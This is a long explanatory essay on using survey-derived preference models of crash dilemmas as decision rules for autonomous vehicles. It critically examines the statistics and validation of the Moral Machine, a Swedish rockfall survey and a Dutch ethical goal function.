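# Survey-derived preference models of crash choices as decision rules for autonomous vehicles, and what validating them would require

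## What is a preference model of crash choices, and how would a vehicle use one?

A preference model of crash choices is a statistical model of how people answer questions about unavoidable harm on the road. Researchers describe a crash to survey respondents, ask what a self-driving car should do, and estimate how much each feature of the situation affects their answers, such as the number of people who would die or whether a pedestrian was crossing against the light. The fitted model scores each action available to the car. Some researchers propose installing the model in the vehicle, where the scores would determine what the car does.

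In *Should it stay, or swerve?* (2024), Habla, Kataria and colleagues asked 1,317 people in Sweden to consider a fully autonomous car travelling at the speed limit with passengers on board. People on a pedestrian crossing ahead have already reached the other lane, so the car doesn't need to slow down. A huge rock then falls from a roadside slope into the car's path, too close for it to stop. If the car continues forward, it hits the rock and everyone inside dies. If it swerves left, it kills everyone on the crossing. Respondents saw different combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians, and stated how they wanted the car programmed for each. A crash dilemma is a described situation like this one, in which every action open to the vehicle harms someone and the choice is about who is harmed.

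Someone has to decide in advance how an automated car should choose in a crash, because its software is written beforehand, whereas a human driver's choice doesn't have to be settled ahead of time. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that these vehicles can predict several crash paths and select one, that some of these selections have a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to encode complex human morals in software. A survey-derived model is an attempt to get around this last difficulty by estimating those morals from survey answers instead of writing them down directly.

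A vehicle's decision rule is the procedure it uses to choose among the available actions, and its decision module is the software that applies it. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) proposes a vehicle that simulates the outcome of each action, scores that outcome with survey-derived weights and chooses the action with the best score. Reed Mobility (2023), a consultancy, reports a 2021 proposal to make scoring functions of this type compulsory for self-driving systems. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) sets out a sequence in which legislators would first agree and enact the function, and vehicles would then use it to find the action with the highest utility, including in fairly ordinary decisions such as how fast to drive or when to mount the pavement.

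### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey data on crash dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a "serious game". Visitors saw pictures of two possible outcomes of the same crash and answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they preferred. In one example, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

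The site served these dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was entirely random. The other twelve included two for each of six contrasts: men against women, young against old, fit against less fit, high social status against low, humans against pets, and more lives against fewer. Each of the twelve also randomly varied which group the car would spare if it did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Together, these nine factors allowed about 26 million possible dilemmas. Practically no visitor saw the same one twice, so the data cannot show how often a person would repeat an answer.

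Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each factor, they calculated the difference between the probabilities of sparing characters on each side of the contrast, such as young and old, averaged over everything else that varied. The difference for age was 0.49. Since one of the two groups always dies, this means about three in four answers spared the younger group. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They showed weaker but clear preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

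Awad and colleagues offered the three strongest preferences as "building blocks for discussions of universal machine ethics", though policymakers might not endorse them. Their main example is Germany, where an official ethics commission ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age. The Moral Machine answers conflict with that rule. They concluded that a government that gives children no special status should be ready to explain why and should expect a backlash, but not that Germany should change its rule. They added that their respondents had selected themselves, and that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer. But near the end of the paper they also looked forward to machines that, "unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has settled them, so it is understandable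 that readers took the paper for the beginnings of a blueprint.

An average over millions of combinations would still be an incomplete guide for a vehicle. A policymaker can learn from it that age matters a good deal to respondents, but a car in a crash needs a score for the one combination it faces, such as two elderly pedestrians crossing legally versus one child in the back seat.

It is also unclear what the averages mean. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) object in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* that nobody can tell from the Moral Machine why respondents spared children. Respondents might have thought that children are less able to get out of the way, or that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life. This matters in practice because the two reasons can support different choices in new situations. A frail man of eighty is also slow to get out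 of the way, so the first reason would favor sparing him, but the second would not. The paper also objects that the site compared attributes at random and so obscured the influence of each. This objection seems weaker, because random variation is what allows an analyst to separate one attribute's influence from another's.

### From answers to weights

The standard way to turn survey answers into a usable score is a discrete choice experiment, in which each question offers a few options described by the same attributes. The researcher chooses how the attributes vary so that the weight of each can be estimated separately. If every crossing with many pedestrians also had children on it, the researcher couldn't separate the effect of the number of pedestrians from the effect of their age. Habla and colleagues therefore kept the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians uncorrelated across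 questions, and randomly assigned respondents to versions of the rockfall scenario that differed in the pedestrians' age and blame. When adults were crossing rightfully, 78% of choices had the car continue forward and kill its passengers. The share fell to 61% when the pedestrians had walked out on a red light, and rose to 89% when they were ten-year-old children.

Those percentages pool all the combinations of numbers. To get a score for a single combination, the researcher assumes a formula. The simplest is a weighted sum:

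`U = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ...`

Each x is the value of an attribute (three deaths, one lane departure), and each w is its attribute weight, the amount by which each unit of that attribute raises or lowers the option's score U. A plain weighted sum is simple but restrictive, because the fifth death must lower the score by exactly as much as the first, and a fixed amount of one harm must always offset a fixed amount of another. The researcher builds in these restrictions before any respondent has answered.

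People do not always choose the option with the higher score. The model accounts for this by adding to each score a random term, which stands for everything the researcher has left out. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter on travel choices, lists the assumptions that turn this idea into a logit model: the random terms follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and they are independent of one another across options and across observations. The probability of choosing A from a pair is then exp(U_A) divided by exp(U_A) + exp(U_B), where exp is the exponential function. Dividing top and bottom by exp(U_A) gives the more convenient form:

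`P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(U_A - U_B)))`

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and rises towards one as A's lead grows. The curve is S-shaped, steepest around one half and nearly flat near the ends.

Researchers estimate the weights by maximum likelihood estimation. Any set of weights implies a probability for each answer the respondents gave. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole data set under those weights, and a computer searches for the weights that make it as large as possible.

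Suppose, using invented weights, that a model scores each option by adding -0.8 for each person killed and -0.6 if the car leaves its lane. The car can swerve and kill one person (option A) or stay in its lane and kill two (option B).

- U_A = (-0.8 × 1) + (-0.6 × 1) = -1.4
- U_B = (-0.8 × 2) + (-0.6 × 0) = -1.6
- U_A - U_B = 0.2
- P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-0.2)) ≈ 0.55

So the model predicts that about 55 answers in 100 will favour swerving. With three people in the lane instead of two, the difference grows to 1.0 and the probability to about 0.73. With only one person in the lane, swerving saves nobody on balance, so the difference falls to -0.6 and the probability to about 0.35.

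### From a probability to a fixed rule

To turn the fitted model into a decision rule, the designer drops the last line of that calculation. The vehicle lists the actions open to it, computes U for each, and takes the action with the highest U. In the invented example, it would swerve in every crash with those features, even though the model estimates that 45 in 100 answers would have been against swerving.

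The same thing happens with real weights. Alongside a more elaborate model, Habla and colleagues report a simple logit for the version in which adults cross rightfully. The weights are about -0.405 per passenger killed and -0.382 per pedestrian killed, with a constant of 1.366 in favour of continuing forward, which reflects a general reluctance to have the car swerve. With one pedestrian on the crossing, the formula gives the following.

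| Passengers in the car | Probability of choosing "continue forward" (passengers die) | Action with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | Continue |
| 2 | 72% | Continue |
| 3 | 63% | Continue |
| 4 | 53% | Continue |
| 5 | 43% | Swerve |

The left-hand columns show opinion shifting gradually as the number of passengers increases, whereas the rule on the right switches from one decision to the other at a single point. With four passengers, the car would always kill all four to spare one pedestrian, because the predicted split is 53 to 47 in favor of doing so.

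The position of that jump is uncertain. In the more elaborate model, which lets the weights vary from person to person, the average respondent is indifferent at 4.38 passengers, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.89 to 4.87. Because the interval includes four, the survey does not settle whether the average respondent would want a car with four passengers to swerve. The paper is also inconsistent, placing the change to "swerve" at the fourth passenger in the introduction and at the fifth in the results. This discrepancy is minor in an article about public attitudes, but in a decision module it would determine who dies when the car has four passengers.

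The rule also ignores how much people agree. Multiplying both invented weights by ten raises the probability of swerving from 55% to 88%, but swerving has the higher score either way. The vehicle can therefore act the same way whether the public is nearly unanimous or almost evenly divided. With more than two actions, the chosen one may not have majority support. For example, if three actions have nearly equal scores, the highest-scoring one can have a probability barely over a third.

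A 53% probability is also ambiguous because it could mean either that everybody wavers or that the population contains two firm camps. An aggregate model, which uses one set of weights for everybody, cannot distinguish the two. The individual answers in the Swedish data point mostly to camps. The average respondent changes her mind somewhere between four and five passengers, but in the version with adults crossing rightfully, 53% of respondents had the car continue forward in every question they answered, whatever the numbers, and 8% had it swerve in every one.

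A fixed rule can still be defended. Elections also turn narrow majorities into single outcomes, and a car that behaves the same way in the same circumstances is easier to inspect. A designer could instead have the vehicle choose at random according to the predicted probabilities, which would reproduce the division of opinion across many crashes. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues list a lottery among the attributes they adopt from biomedical ethics, for cases where the people at risk do not differ much in what they stand to lose. But a respondent who wanted the pedestrian spared did not ask for a 53% chance of it. The designer has to choose between a fixed rule and a lottery, because the survey answers do not settle the question.

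### Three claims about one model

A paper that presents a fitted preference model may claim that the model describes how a group answered, that it predicts what a particular person would decide, or that it is suitable for governing a vehicle. It is easy to miss a shift from one claim to another, and there can be good evidence for one but poor or no evidence for the others.

The most modest claim for a preference model is that it describes a group's preferences, and that claim must always name the group. The Swedish weights summarise the preferences of a sample of Swedish adults in the spring of 2017. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, so weights that describe one public well may not fit another.

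To predict a person's decision, the model has to do well on answers it has not already seen. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that best fit the data in hand, including chance patterns, so a model tends to look better on those data than it will on new ones. A held-out test avoids this problem by using data that played no part in building or fitting the model. A common form is cross-validation, in which the analyst splits the data into parts and tests on each part a model fitted to the others. The test is harder or easier depending on what the analyst holds out. Predicting further answers from the same respondents is easier than predicting strangers' answers, and predicting strangers' answers in familiar scenarios is easier than predicting anyone's in a new kind of crash. *Postestimation Uncertainty in Limited Dependent Variable Models* argues that researchers almost always report the usual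 summary figure, the "percentage correctly predicted", in a way that makes it appear more precise than it is. A model can also reproduce a group's proportions perfectly but be little help in predicting what each member will choose. If 53 people in 100 choose to continue, someone who guesses "continue" for each of them is right 53 times.

To claim that a preference model is fit to govern a car's decisions, one must also show that the car can measure the relevant attributes in a crash, that the law permits it to use them, and that survey respondents' answers should bind people on the road, who may have different preferences and were not asked. The claim also raises the question of whether the model rests on the right kind of preference. Stated preferences are what people say they would choose, or want chosen, in a described situation, while revealed preferences are inferred from what people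 do when the consequences are real. The Moral Machine and the Swedish survey measure only stated preferences, although both papers call them "revealed" in the everyday sense of the word. What people state also depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026), for example, reports a stated-choice experiment with 1,032 Koreans on how a car's moral programming affects people's willingness to adopt it, not on how the car ought to behave.

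Gros and colleagues concede that answers to the hypothetical scenarios in their choice experiment may not match real decisions, and that respondents faced with complicated options may fall back on shortcuts, which the model then records as preferences. They call it crucial to validate the model against real-world behaviour or realistic simulations. This makes sense if the aim is to predict what people do, but it is less clear what the comparison would prove about a decision rule. A driver who jerks the wheel within half a second may be acting on reflex rather than on any view about whom cars should spare, so a designer could not tell from a mismatch alone whether to follow the survey or the behaviour.

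## How well do these models predict choices they were not fitted to?

Before comparing a preference model with behaviour on the road, researchers can run an easier test of whether it predicts more answers to the same survey. The ethical goal function that Gros and colleagues published in December 2025 is worth examining closely because they propose it for use in vehicles, print its weights and report a held-out test. They say the model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

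### The ethical goal function

Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people with posters and announcements on a Dutch university campus, and removed two after checks for inattention. Of the sample, 78% were students and 80% were aged 18 to 24. Each respondent answered 24 questions drawn at random from a pool of 30. A question set out two possible actions by the car in a table, with a row for each of six attributes:

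- physical harm
- psychological damage
- the victim's moral responsibility for the situation
- "fair innings", meaning how much of a life the victim has already lived
- the legality of the car's action
- environmental harm

Respondents could pick one of two actions or "no choice", which meant the car would do nothing. The number of victims is not among the six attributes, so changing the number of deaths from one to five doesn't change the function's output.

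The researchers expected physical harm to outweigh everything else, so they never put a serious outcome and a mild one in the same question. Both actions led to severe injury or death in the 12 "critical" questions, and to a minor injury or none in the 18 "non-critical" questions. The researchers fitted a separate logit model to each group.

The decision rule joins the two models with a first stage. If one action belongs to the mild group and the other to the serious group, the car takes the mild one. It compares scores only when both actions belong to the same group. Gros and colleagues based the first stage on a pilot study in which physical harm dominated people's choices. This stage is plausible, but the survey never tested it, because no respondent had to choose between actions from different groups.

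In a sample question from the paper, both actions cause a minor injury and low distress, so in the second stage those two attributes cancel out and the choice depends on the other four.

| Attribute | Option 1 | Weight | Option 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Victim of external factors | -0.91 | No responsibility | -0.72 |
| Fair innings | Fully lived life | -0.48 | Partial life | -0.63 |
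| Legality | Minor infraction | -0.58 | Severe violation | -0.99 |
| Environmental harm | High impact | -1.00 | Minimal impact | -0.34 |
| Total | | -2.97 | | -2.68 |

Option 2 scores 0.29 higher, so the car would commit the severe violation. The survey's examples of a severe violation are running a red light and driving on the wrong side of the road. Ignoring a small constant for the order of the options, the model predicts that about 57% of respondents would also choose option 2.

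### What the weights would have a car do

For the critical questions, Gros and colleagues report weights of +0.45 for a severe injury and -0.70 for a death. Only differences between scores matter, so the positive sign doesn't mean that respondents liked severe injuries. The relevant number is the gap of 1.15 between the two weights.

For legality, the weights are 0 for a fully legal action, -1.71 for a minor infraction, -1.24 for a moderate one and -1.87 for a severe one. The survey's example of a minor infraction is briefly crossing into a bus-only lane to avoid an obstacle. Suppose a car can either stay within the law and kill someone, or cross briefly into the bus lane and severely injure the same person instead. Both outcomes are in the serious group, so the scores decide:

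- Stay legal and kill: -0.70 + 0 = -0.70
- Enter the bus lane and injure: 0.45 - 1.71 = -1.26

A car following the published weights would kill the person. Respondents are very unlikely to have wanted this. When the researchers asked which attributes a car should always take into account, every respondent named physical harm and 13% named legality. Another 21% said a car should never consider legality.

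The weights for age have a similar problem. In critical questions, the penalty is -1.77 for harming someone aged 20 to 49 and -1.30 for harming a child, so the car would hit the child if other things were equal. Gros and colleagues describe the age weights as a bias towards preserving younger lives, which is true of the overall pattern but not of this comparison. The gap of 0.47 is also very imprecise, with a standard error of roughly 0.39, based on the standard errors of the two estimates and the paper's reported correlation of 0.82 between them. The survey therefore gives no good reason to think that respondents cared less about children, but a decision rule that uses only the estimated weights would still act on the gap.

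The design explains much of this. Each of the twelve critical questions yields one number, which measures how strongly the group preferred one action to the other. The model's 14 differences between attribute levels must be estimated from these twelve numbers. Physical harm and psychological damage had two levels in these questions, so they account for one difference each, and the other four attributes account for three each. More respondents would make the twelve numbers more precise but would not add to them. The only other information comes from how often people answered "no choice", which they did in about 3% of answers.

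With so little information, it is hard to estimate many of the weights separately, so their estimates are strongly correlated. In the critical model, 13 pairs of weights had correlations stronger than 0.8, and in the non-critical model 30 pairs did. Gros and colleagues first read many of these correlations as evidence of moral connections in respondents' minds, for instance between severe trauma and the victim's responsibility, though they allow that one of them may come from the design of the scenarios. Later in the paper, they remove parameters to reduce the correlations, correctly treating them as a statistical problem instead.

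### How good is the reported fit?

Gros and colleagues report a fit of 0.43 for the critical model and 0.46 for the non-critical model, and call the first "strong". The measure is McFadden's rho-squared, which compares the fitted model with a null model that ignores the attributes:

`rho-squared = 1 - (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood of the null)`

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all the answers together. It is negative, and closer to zero is better. A rho-squared of 0 means that the attributes did not improve the log-likelihood.

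The result depends on which null model the analyst picks. The paper doesn't spell out its choice, but a null that gives each of the three options a probability of one third reproduces the published figures exactly:

- Critical: 837 answers × ln(1/3) = -919.5, and 1 - (523.92 / 919.5) = 0.43
- Non-critical: 1,251 answers × ln(1/3) = -1,374.4, and 1 - (741.48 / 1,374.4) = 0.46

This null model predicts that a third of all answers will be "no choice", but only 72 of the 2,088 answers (3.4%) were. The fitted models therefore outperform it partly because they reflect how seldom people decline to answer, which has nothing to do with ethics.

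A fairer null would know that rate and split the remaining answers evenly between the two actions, giving 3.45% to "no choice" and 48.28% to each action. Its average log-likelihood per answer is:

`0.0345 × ln(0.0345) + 0.9655 × ln(0.4828) = -0.819`

The fit then comes out much lower:

- Critical: 837 × -0.819 = -685.7, and 1 - (523.92 / 685.7) = 0.24
- Non-critical: 1,251 × -0.819 = -1,024.9, and 1 - (741.48 / 1,024.9) = 0.28

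These two figures are approximate because the paper reports the "no choice" rate only for both groups of questions combined. Across all 2,088 answers, where this problem doesn't arise, the fit falls from 0.45 to 0.26. A model based only on how often people decline to choose, with no information about the crashes, would score 0.25 on the paper's own scale, more than half the full models' score.

The attributes improve the models' fit. Under the fairer null, the answers people chose have a typical probability (geometric mean) of about 44%, and the fitted models raise this to 53% and 55%. But these figures are for the same answers that the researchers used to estimate the models' 23 and 25 parameters, so some of the improvement will come from fitting chance variation in those answers.

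### Where the 63.8% comes from

The held-out test addresses that problem, but it uses different models from the ones whose weights the paper reports. Gros and colleagues first cut each model to about 14 parameters by dropping or merging attribute levels that were highly correlated or statistically weak. They then ran a cross-validation with the answers split into five parts (folds). Accuracy averaged 63.8%, ranging from 57.5% to 66.6% across the folds. The paper doesn't report weights for the smaller models, so a reader can't check whether they also rank entering a bus lane as worse than killing someone.

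The accuracy figure excludes everyone who answered "no choice". Counting those answers as misses would lower it to about 61.6%. The exclusion is a minor issue, and it is defensible because a car has to do one thing or the other.

The researchers apparently decided which levels to drop after fitting the larger models to all the data. If so, the answers in each test fold had already influenced the form of the model, so those answers were not strictly held out. Repeating the pruning within each round of cross-validation, using only the training folds, would avoid this. The effect here is probably small because the correlations between weights depend mostly on the questions rather than on how people answered them, although the significance tests do depend on the answers.

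Gros and colleagues also don't say how they divided the data, but they must have split it by answer rather than by respondent. The five folds contain 418, 418, 418, 417 and 417 answers, which is the most even way to divide 2,088. Every respondent gave 24 answers, so keeping each respondent's answers together would have made every fold size a multiple of 24. If Gros and colleagues shuffled the answers first, almost every respondent and every question appeared in both the training data and the test data. If they didn't, and the file listed respondents one after another, most respondents' answers would all fall in a single fold, and the test would come closer to predicting the choices of new people.

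That uncertainty matters less for this model because it is an aggregate model. It has no weights for individuals, so it gains little from having seen a respondent's other answers. Testing the model on people excluded from the fitting would mainly show whether about 70 students are enough to represent the rest.

Holding out whole questions would be a much harder test, and one more relevant to a vehicle, since a real crash is unlikely to match any of the 30. Each question received about 70 answers, and under a shuffled split about 56 of those were in the training data. An analyst could ignore attribute weights, note which option most people preferred in each question, and predict that option for everyone else. Such a lookup table would do well on the shuffled split but would be useless in any crash that wasn't on the list. These data also leave little room for a better test, because holding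 out even two of the twelve critical questions would leave only ten from which to estimate the same differences.

Two other claims go further than the evidence. The abstract says the weights were stable across folds, but the results give only the accuracy and the number of answers for each fold. The paper also points out that the fitting software converged quickly every time. Convergence shows that the software found the best-fitting weights for each fold, but those weights could still differ a good deal between folds.

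The other claim is that respondents were highly consistent. The questionnaire repeated at least one question to check this, but the paper doesn't report how often people gave the same answer twice. It does report that respondents switched between the first and second option in 55.8% of consecutive questions, and that nobody chose the same option throughout. Someone who answered at random would also switch about half the time, so these figures only rule out respondents who always chose the same option. Some respondents told the researchers that they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again, so the results for the repeated question would have been useful.

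Gros and colleagues state several limits. Their respondents were Dutch university students, and the text format may not capture how people would judge a crash they could see. The model has no interactions between attributes, so a child's age can't change how much the child's blame counts. They also found only modest agreement between respondents. They describe the model as a first step and "not as a complete ethical engine for AVs", and they next plan to show people simulated decisions and ask whether these are acceptable. The first author's dissertation, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), makes a bolder claim. Its abstract describes the chapter on the goal function as "demonstrating feasibility for integration into real-time AV systems". The experiment shows that researchers can estimate a function from a questionnaire, but it involved no vehicle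 or real-time system.

### What to compare an accuracy figure with

A score of 63.8% is hard to judge without knowing how much respondents agree with each other. A model can beat guessing by picking up one obvious regularity, but even a perfect aggregate model will score badly if people disagree. If 64% of respondents choose the more popular action in each question, no aggregate model can be right more than 64% of the time. If 95% did, the limit would be 95%, and 63.8% would be a very poor score.

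A model's accuracy should be compared with a floor and a ceiling. A natural floor is the score of a simple rule that requires no survey, such as always saving more lives. If the fitted model barely beats the rule, a designer might as well use the rule, which is easier to explain and inspect. The ceiling for an aggregate model is the score from predicting the majority answer to each question.

Gros and colleagues report neither the accuracy of a simple rule nor the ceiling for an aggregate model. They couldn't have used "save more lives" as the rule, because their questions don't mention numbers, but they could have tried "choose the lesser physical harm" or "choose the more legal action". Their check for fatigue gives some evidence about the ceiling. They report the model's accuracy on early, middle and late questions as 70.1%, 69.6% and 69.1%. All three figures exceed the accuracy on the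 best fold, so they probably come from a model tested on the data it was fitted to. An aggregate model makes the same prediction for everyone who sees a question, so it can't be right more often than the majority answer. If the figures cover the same choices, the majority answers match at least about 70% of them, and the held-out score is at least about six points below the ceiling. Anyone could calculate the exact ceiling from the data, which are in a public repository.

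The best evidence on the lower and upper limits of predictive accuracy comes from the Moral Machine. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) draws on about 12.5 million answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. It fitted a series of models to 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%.

| Model | What it takes into account | Held-out accuracy |
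|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Every character counts the same, including pets | 57.1% |
| Animals vs. people | One weight for humans, one for animals | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | A separate weight for each of 20 character types | 73.2% |
| Expanded | The same, plus swerving and crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Neural network | The same inputs, combined in any way that helps | 77.4% |

The equal-weight model, which is close to a rule of saving more lives, predicts poorly, partly because only two of the thirteen dilemmas in each Moral Machine session contrasted more lives with fewer. A model that distinguishes only people from animals reaches 63.0% accuracy, nearly the same as Gros and colleagues report for their model. Comparing the two figures doesn't show which model is better, because the highest achievable accuracy differs between the two sets of questions. The Moral Machine includes easy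 questions, such as a person against a cat, while the Dutch survey deliberately left out the easiest comparisons.

The neural network, which learns from the data how to combine its inputs, predicted choices better than the simpler models only when it was trained on more than about 100,000 answers. Gros and colleagues had only 2,088 answers, so they were right to use a simple logit.

### What simple models miss

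Agrawal and colleagues used the network to find where the simple models went wrong. They looked for the dilemmas on which the simple model and the network disagreed most, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, added a term for it to the simple model, and repeated the process.

One of the first errors found involves a pregnant woman crossing illegally in front of the car while a cat crosses legally in the other lane. In the data, 78% of respondents spared the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the "expanded" choice model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in weight between the woman and the cat. A car using that model as its decision rule would have run over the woman to spare the cat, even though the model correctly predicted 76% of held-out answers. Average accuracy is weak evidence of whether a model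 makes an absurd choice in a particular case, and a weighted sum is prone to such choices because enough small penalties can always outweigh a large one.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a fuller version of the work, used 15.2 million answers and explains the reason for comparing the simple model with the network rather than with the raw data. The simple model disagreed most with the data on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice. The odd result was almost certainly noise of some kind, and revising the model to fit it would have made the model worse.

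Four rounds of corrections raised the choice model's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's, but increased its number of weights from 22 to more than two hundred. The ceiling, calculated by predicting the majority answer to each dilemma, was 80.4%. This is somewhat too high because the researchers tested the majority answers on the same data they came from. If only one person answered a dilemma, the "majority" is always right. Both models are therefore close to the true ceiling, and a larger network could not do much better without information about the respondents.

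The corrected model would still be risky to install in a car. Its final weights rank a dog slightly above an old man (0.333 against 0.271). The model spares people over pets because of a separate term, worth 1.034, which applies when one side consists of humans and the other of animals. If one side has two old men and the other has an old man and a dog, that term no longer applies, and the basic weights favour the side with the dog. Some other term might correct this, but a designer would have to check. The researchers added each term to fix a type of dilemma that was common in their data, so the model may not give sensible results for types that were rare or absent.

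Agrawal and colleagues split the data by dilemma, so no dilemma in the test set had appeared in training. This is a better test than splitting by answer, because a lookup table of the training dilemmas would fail it. But the new dilemmas were combinations of the same 20 characters, crossing signals and lanes, produced by the same website. The test therefore shows that the model can predict choices between saving an executive and a girl or saving two old women after training on many similar groups, but not how well it would predict choices involving a cyclist, or between a likely broken leg and an unlikely death. To test predictions for new types of situation, an analyst would have to hold out a whole type, for instance by fitting the model without any dilemmas involving children and then predicting those.

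### Calibration

Accuracy also ignores how confident a prediction is. If 51% of people would choose to swerve, a model that predicts 51% and a model that predicts 99% are right equally often. A calibration check distinguishes the two by grouping cases by predicted probability and comparing each group's prediction with the actual answers. In the cases where a well-calibrated model predicts about 70% in favour of an action, about 70% of the answers favour it.

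Agrawal and colleagues checked their neural network's calibration by plotting its prediction for each dilemma against the observed share of answers. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001, close to the 1 and 0 of perfect calibration. The plot appears to include dilemmas that the network had trained on, which makes the result look a little better than it should. It also covers the network rather than the choice model, which a designer would be more likely to use. Gros and colleagues report no calibration check. With only 30 questions, they could have shown the predicted and observed shares for each one, which would have been more informative than a single accuracy figure.

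Calibration matters to the people who have to approve the rule, even if the rule ignores how far the preferred option leads. They may want the car to follow the survey only where the public largely agrees, and to do something else, such as brake in a straight line, where opinion is divided. To do that, they need probabilities they can trust, because an overconfident model would make divided opinion look like consensus.

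### New people, countries and dates

A model that predicts choices in new dilemmas well could still fail on new people. Agrawal and colleagues recruited about 2,000 paid online workers for three experiments and registered their predictions in advance. They predicted that people choosing between saving a human and saving a dog would save the human less often if the human was a criminal, and people did, by 11 to 28 percentage points. Across the three experiments, 36 of the 38 comparisons came out as predicted. This is good evidence that the effects are not peculiar to people who visit the Moral Machine website. However, the experiments tested the direction of a few effects, not how accurately the whole model predicts what these new people would choose.

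Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, tested a neural network on simulated people it had not been trained on. They generated groups of 3,000 virtual respondents, each with its own moral weights drawn from a distribution based roughly on earlier estimates for Danes. A logit formula turned those weights into answers to 13 randomly generated dilemmas. They trained the network on up to 2,000 of the respondents and tested it on another 1,000. They compared it with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates a person's weights by combining that person's answers with assumptions about the population. The network predicted better when the weights in the population had a skewed distribution, which the Bayesian model wrongly assumed to be normal.

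Wiedeman and colleagues report their accuracies only as plotted curves, and the numbers would not be comparable with the others anyway. Their simulated respondents are built to choose by adding up fixed weights, so the experiment can't show whether humans choose that way, but it is useful for comparing methods when the correct answer is known. In the main version of the simulation, even a model given each simulated person's exact weights made mistakes, because the formula leaves part of each choice to chance.

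Analysts could also hold out data by country or date. For example, they could fit a model to every country but one and predict the answers from the country left out. The Moral Machine data are well suited to this. Awad and colleagues found that some groups of countries put much less weight on youth, which suggests that the model would do worse in some places than in others. Gros and colleagues accept that their weights reflect a Dutch population and propose repeating the experiment elsewhere. That would give each country its own function but leave open what a car should do when it crosses a border.

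A test by date would fit the model to earlier answers and predict later ones. Cars stay in use for many years, and people's views about what an automated car should do may change once they have ridden in one. Only 15% of the Dutch respondents said they were very familiar with automated vehicles. Gros and colleagues expect values to change and propose updating the function through repeated rounds of public feedback. How often it would need updating depends on how quickly its predictions go out of date, which a single round of answers can't show.

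## Can a model say what one particular person would decide?

An aggregate model makes the same prediction for everyone, so it can describe a group exactly and still be wrong about many of its members. An individual-level model, which has separate weights for each person, could correct those errors if people hold different but stable views, but not if each person's answers change from one occasion to the next. Distinguishing these cases requires asking the same people more than once.

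Whether a model needs to predict individual decisions depends on whose decision the car is meant to carry out. A manufacturer that promised each owner a car that decides as they would needs such predictions, while a legislature choosing one rule for every car needs to know only what the group prefers.

### The most a single rule can match

Gros and colleagues don't report the highest accuracy that an aggregate model could reach on their Dutch survey, but a reader can estimate it from the Krippendorff's alpha they give, which is 0.29. Alpha measures how far respondents agree beyond what chance would produce:

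`alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)`

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs of respondents who gave different answers to the same question. Expected disagreement is the share of pairs that would differ if answers were drawn at random from the whole survey, regardless of question. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees on every question and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance.

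Converting alpha into a limit on accuracy takes a few assumptions. Alpha has to cover all the questions and treat the answers as unordered categories. It also has to be possible to ignore the few "no choice" answers, and respondents must have picked each of the two options about equally often overall. Two answers drawn at random would then differ half the time, which gives:

- Expected disagreement: 0.5
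- Observed disagreement: (1 - 0.29) × 0.5 = 0.355
- Observed agreement: 1 - 0.355 = 0.645

So two respondents agree on a question about 64% of the time.

Now let p be the share of respondents who prefer the more popular action in a question. Two of them agree if both pick that action or both pick the other one:

`p² + (1 - p)² = 0.645`, which gives p ≈ 0.77

A rule that always predicts the most popular action would therefore match about 77% of answers, and no rule that makes the same predictions for every respondent could match more.

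That calculation also assumes that opinion splits in the same proportion on every question. If it doesn't, the limit is lower. At the extreme, respondents are unanimous on 29% of the questions and evenly split on the rest. Two people would still agree 64.5% of the time, but the best single rule would match only 64.5% of answers. The true limit lies between 64.5% and 77%. Since the paper's fatigue check suggested a limit of at least about 70%, it is probably between 70% and 77%, or 6 to 13 points above the held-out score.

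Even a perfect aggregate model would mispredict about a quarter of the Dutch answers, and alpha can't show whether those errors are spread evenly across respondents or involve the same people each time. In the Swedish rockfall survey, such a model's errors would often involve the same people, such as the small minority who had the car swerve in every question. A few of each person's answers would have been enough to predict the rest.

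### Separate weights for each person

Those few answers are rarely enough to fit a separate logit model to each person. A Moral Machine session produces 13 answers, and a model of the site's dilemmas can easily need more weights than that. Many different sets of weights would then fit one person's answers perfectly but predict different choices in the next dilemma.

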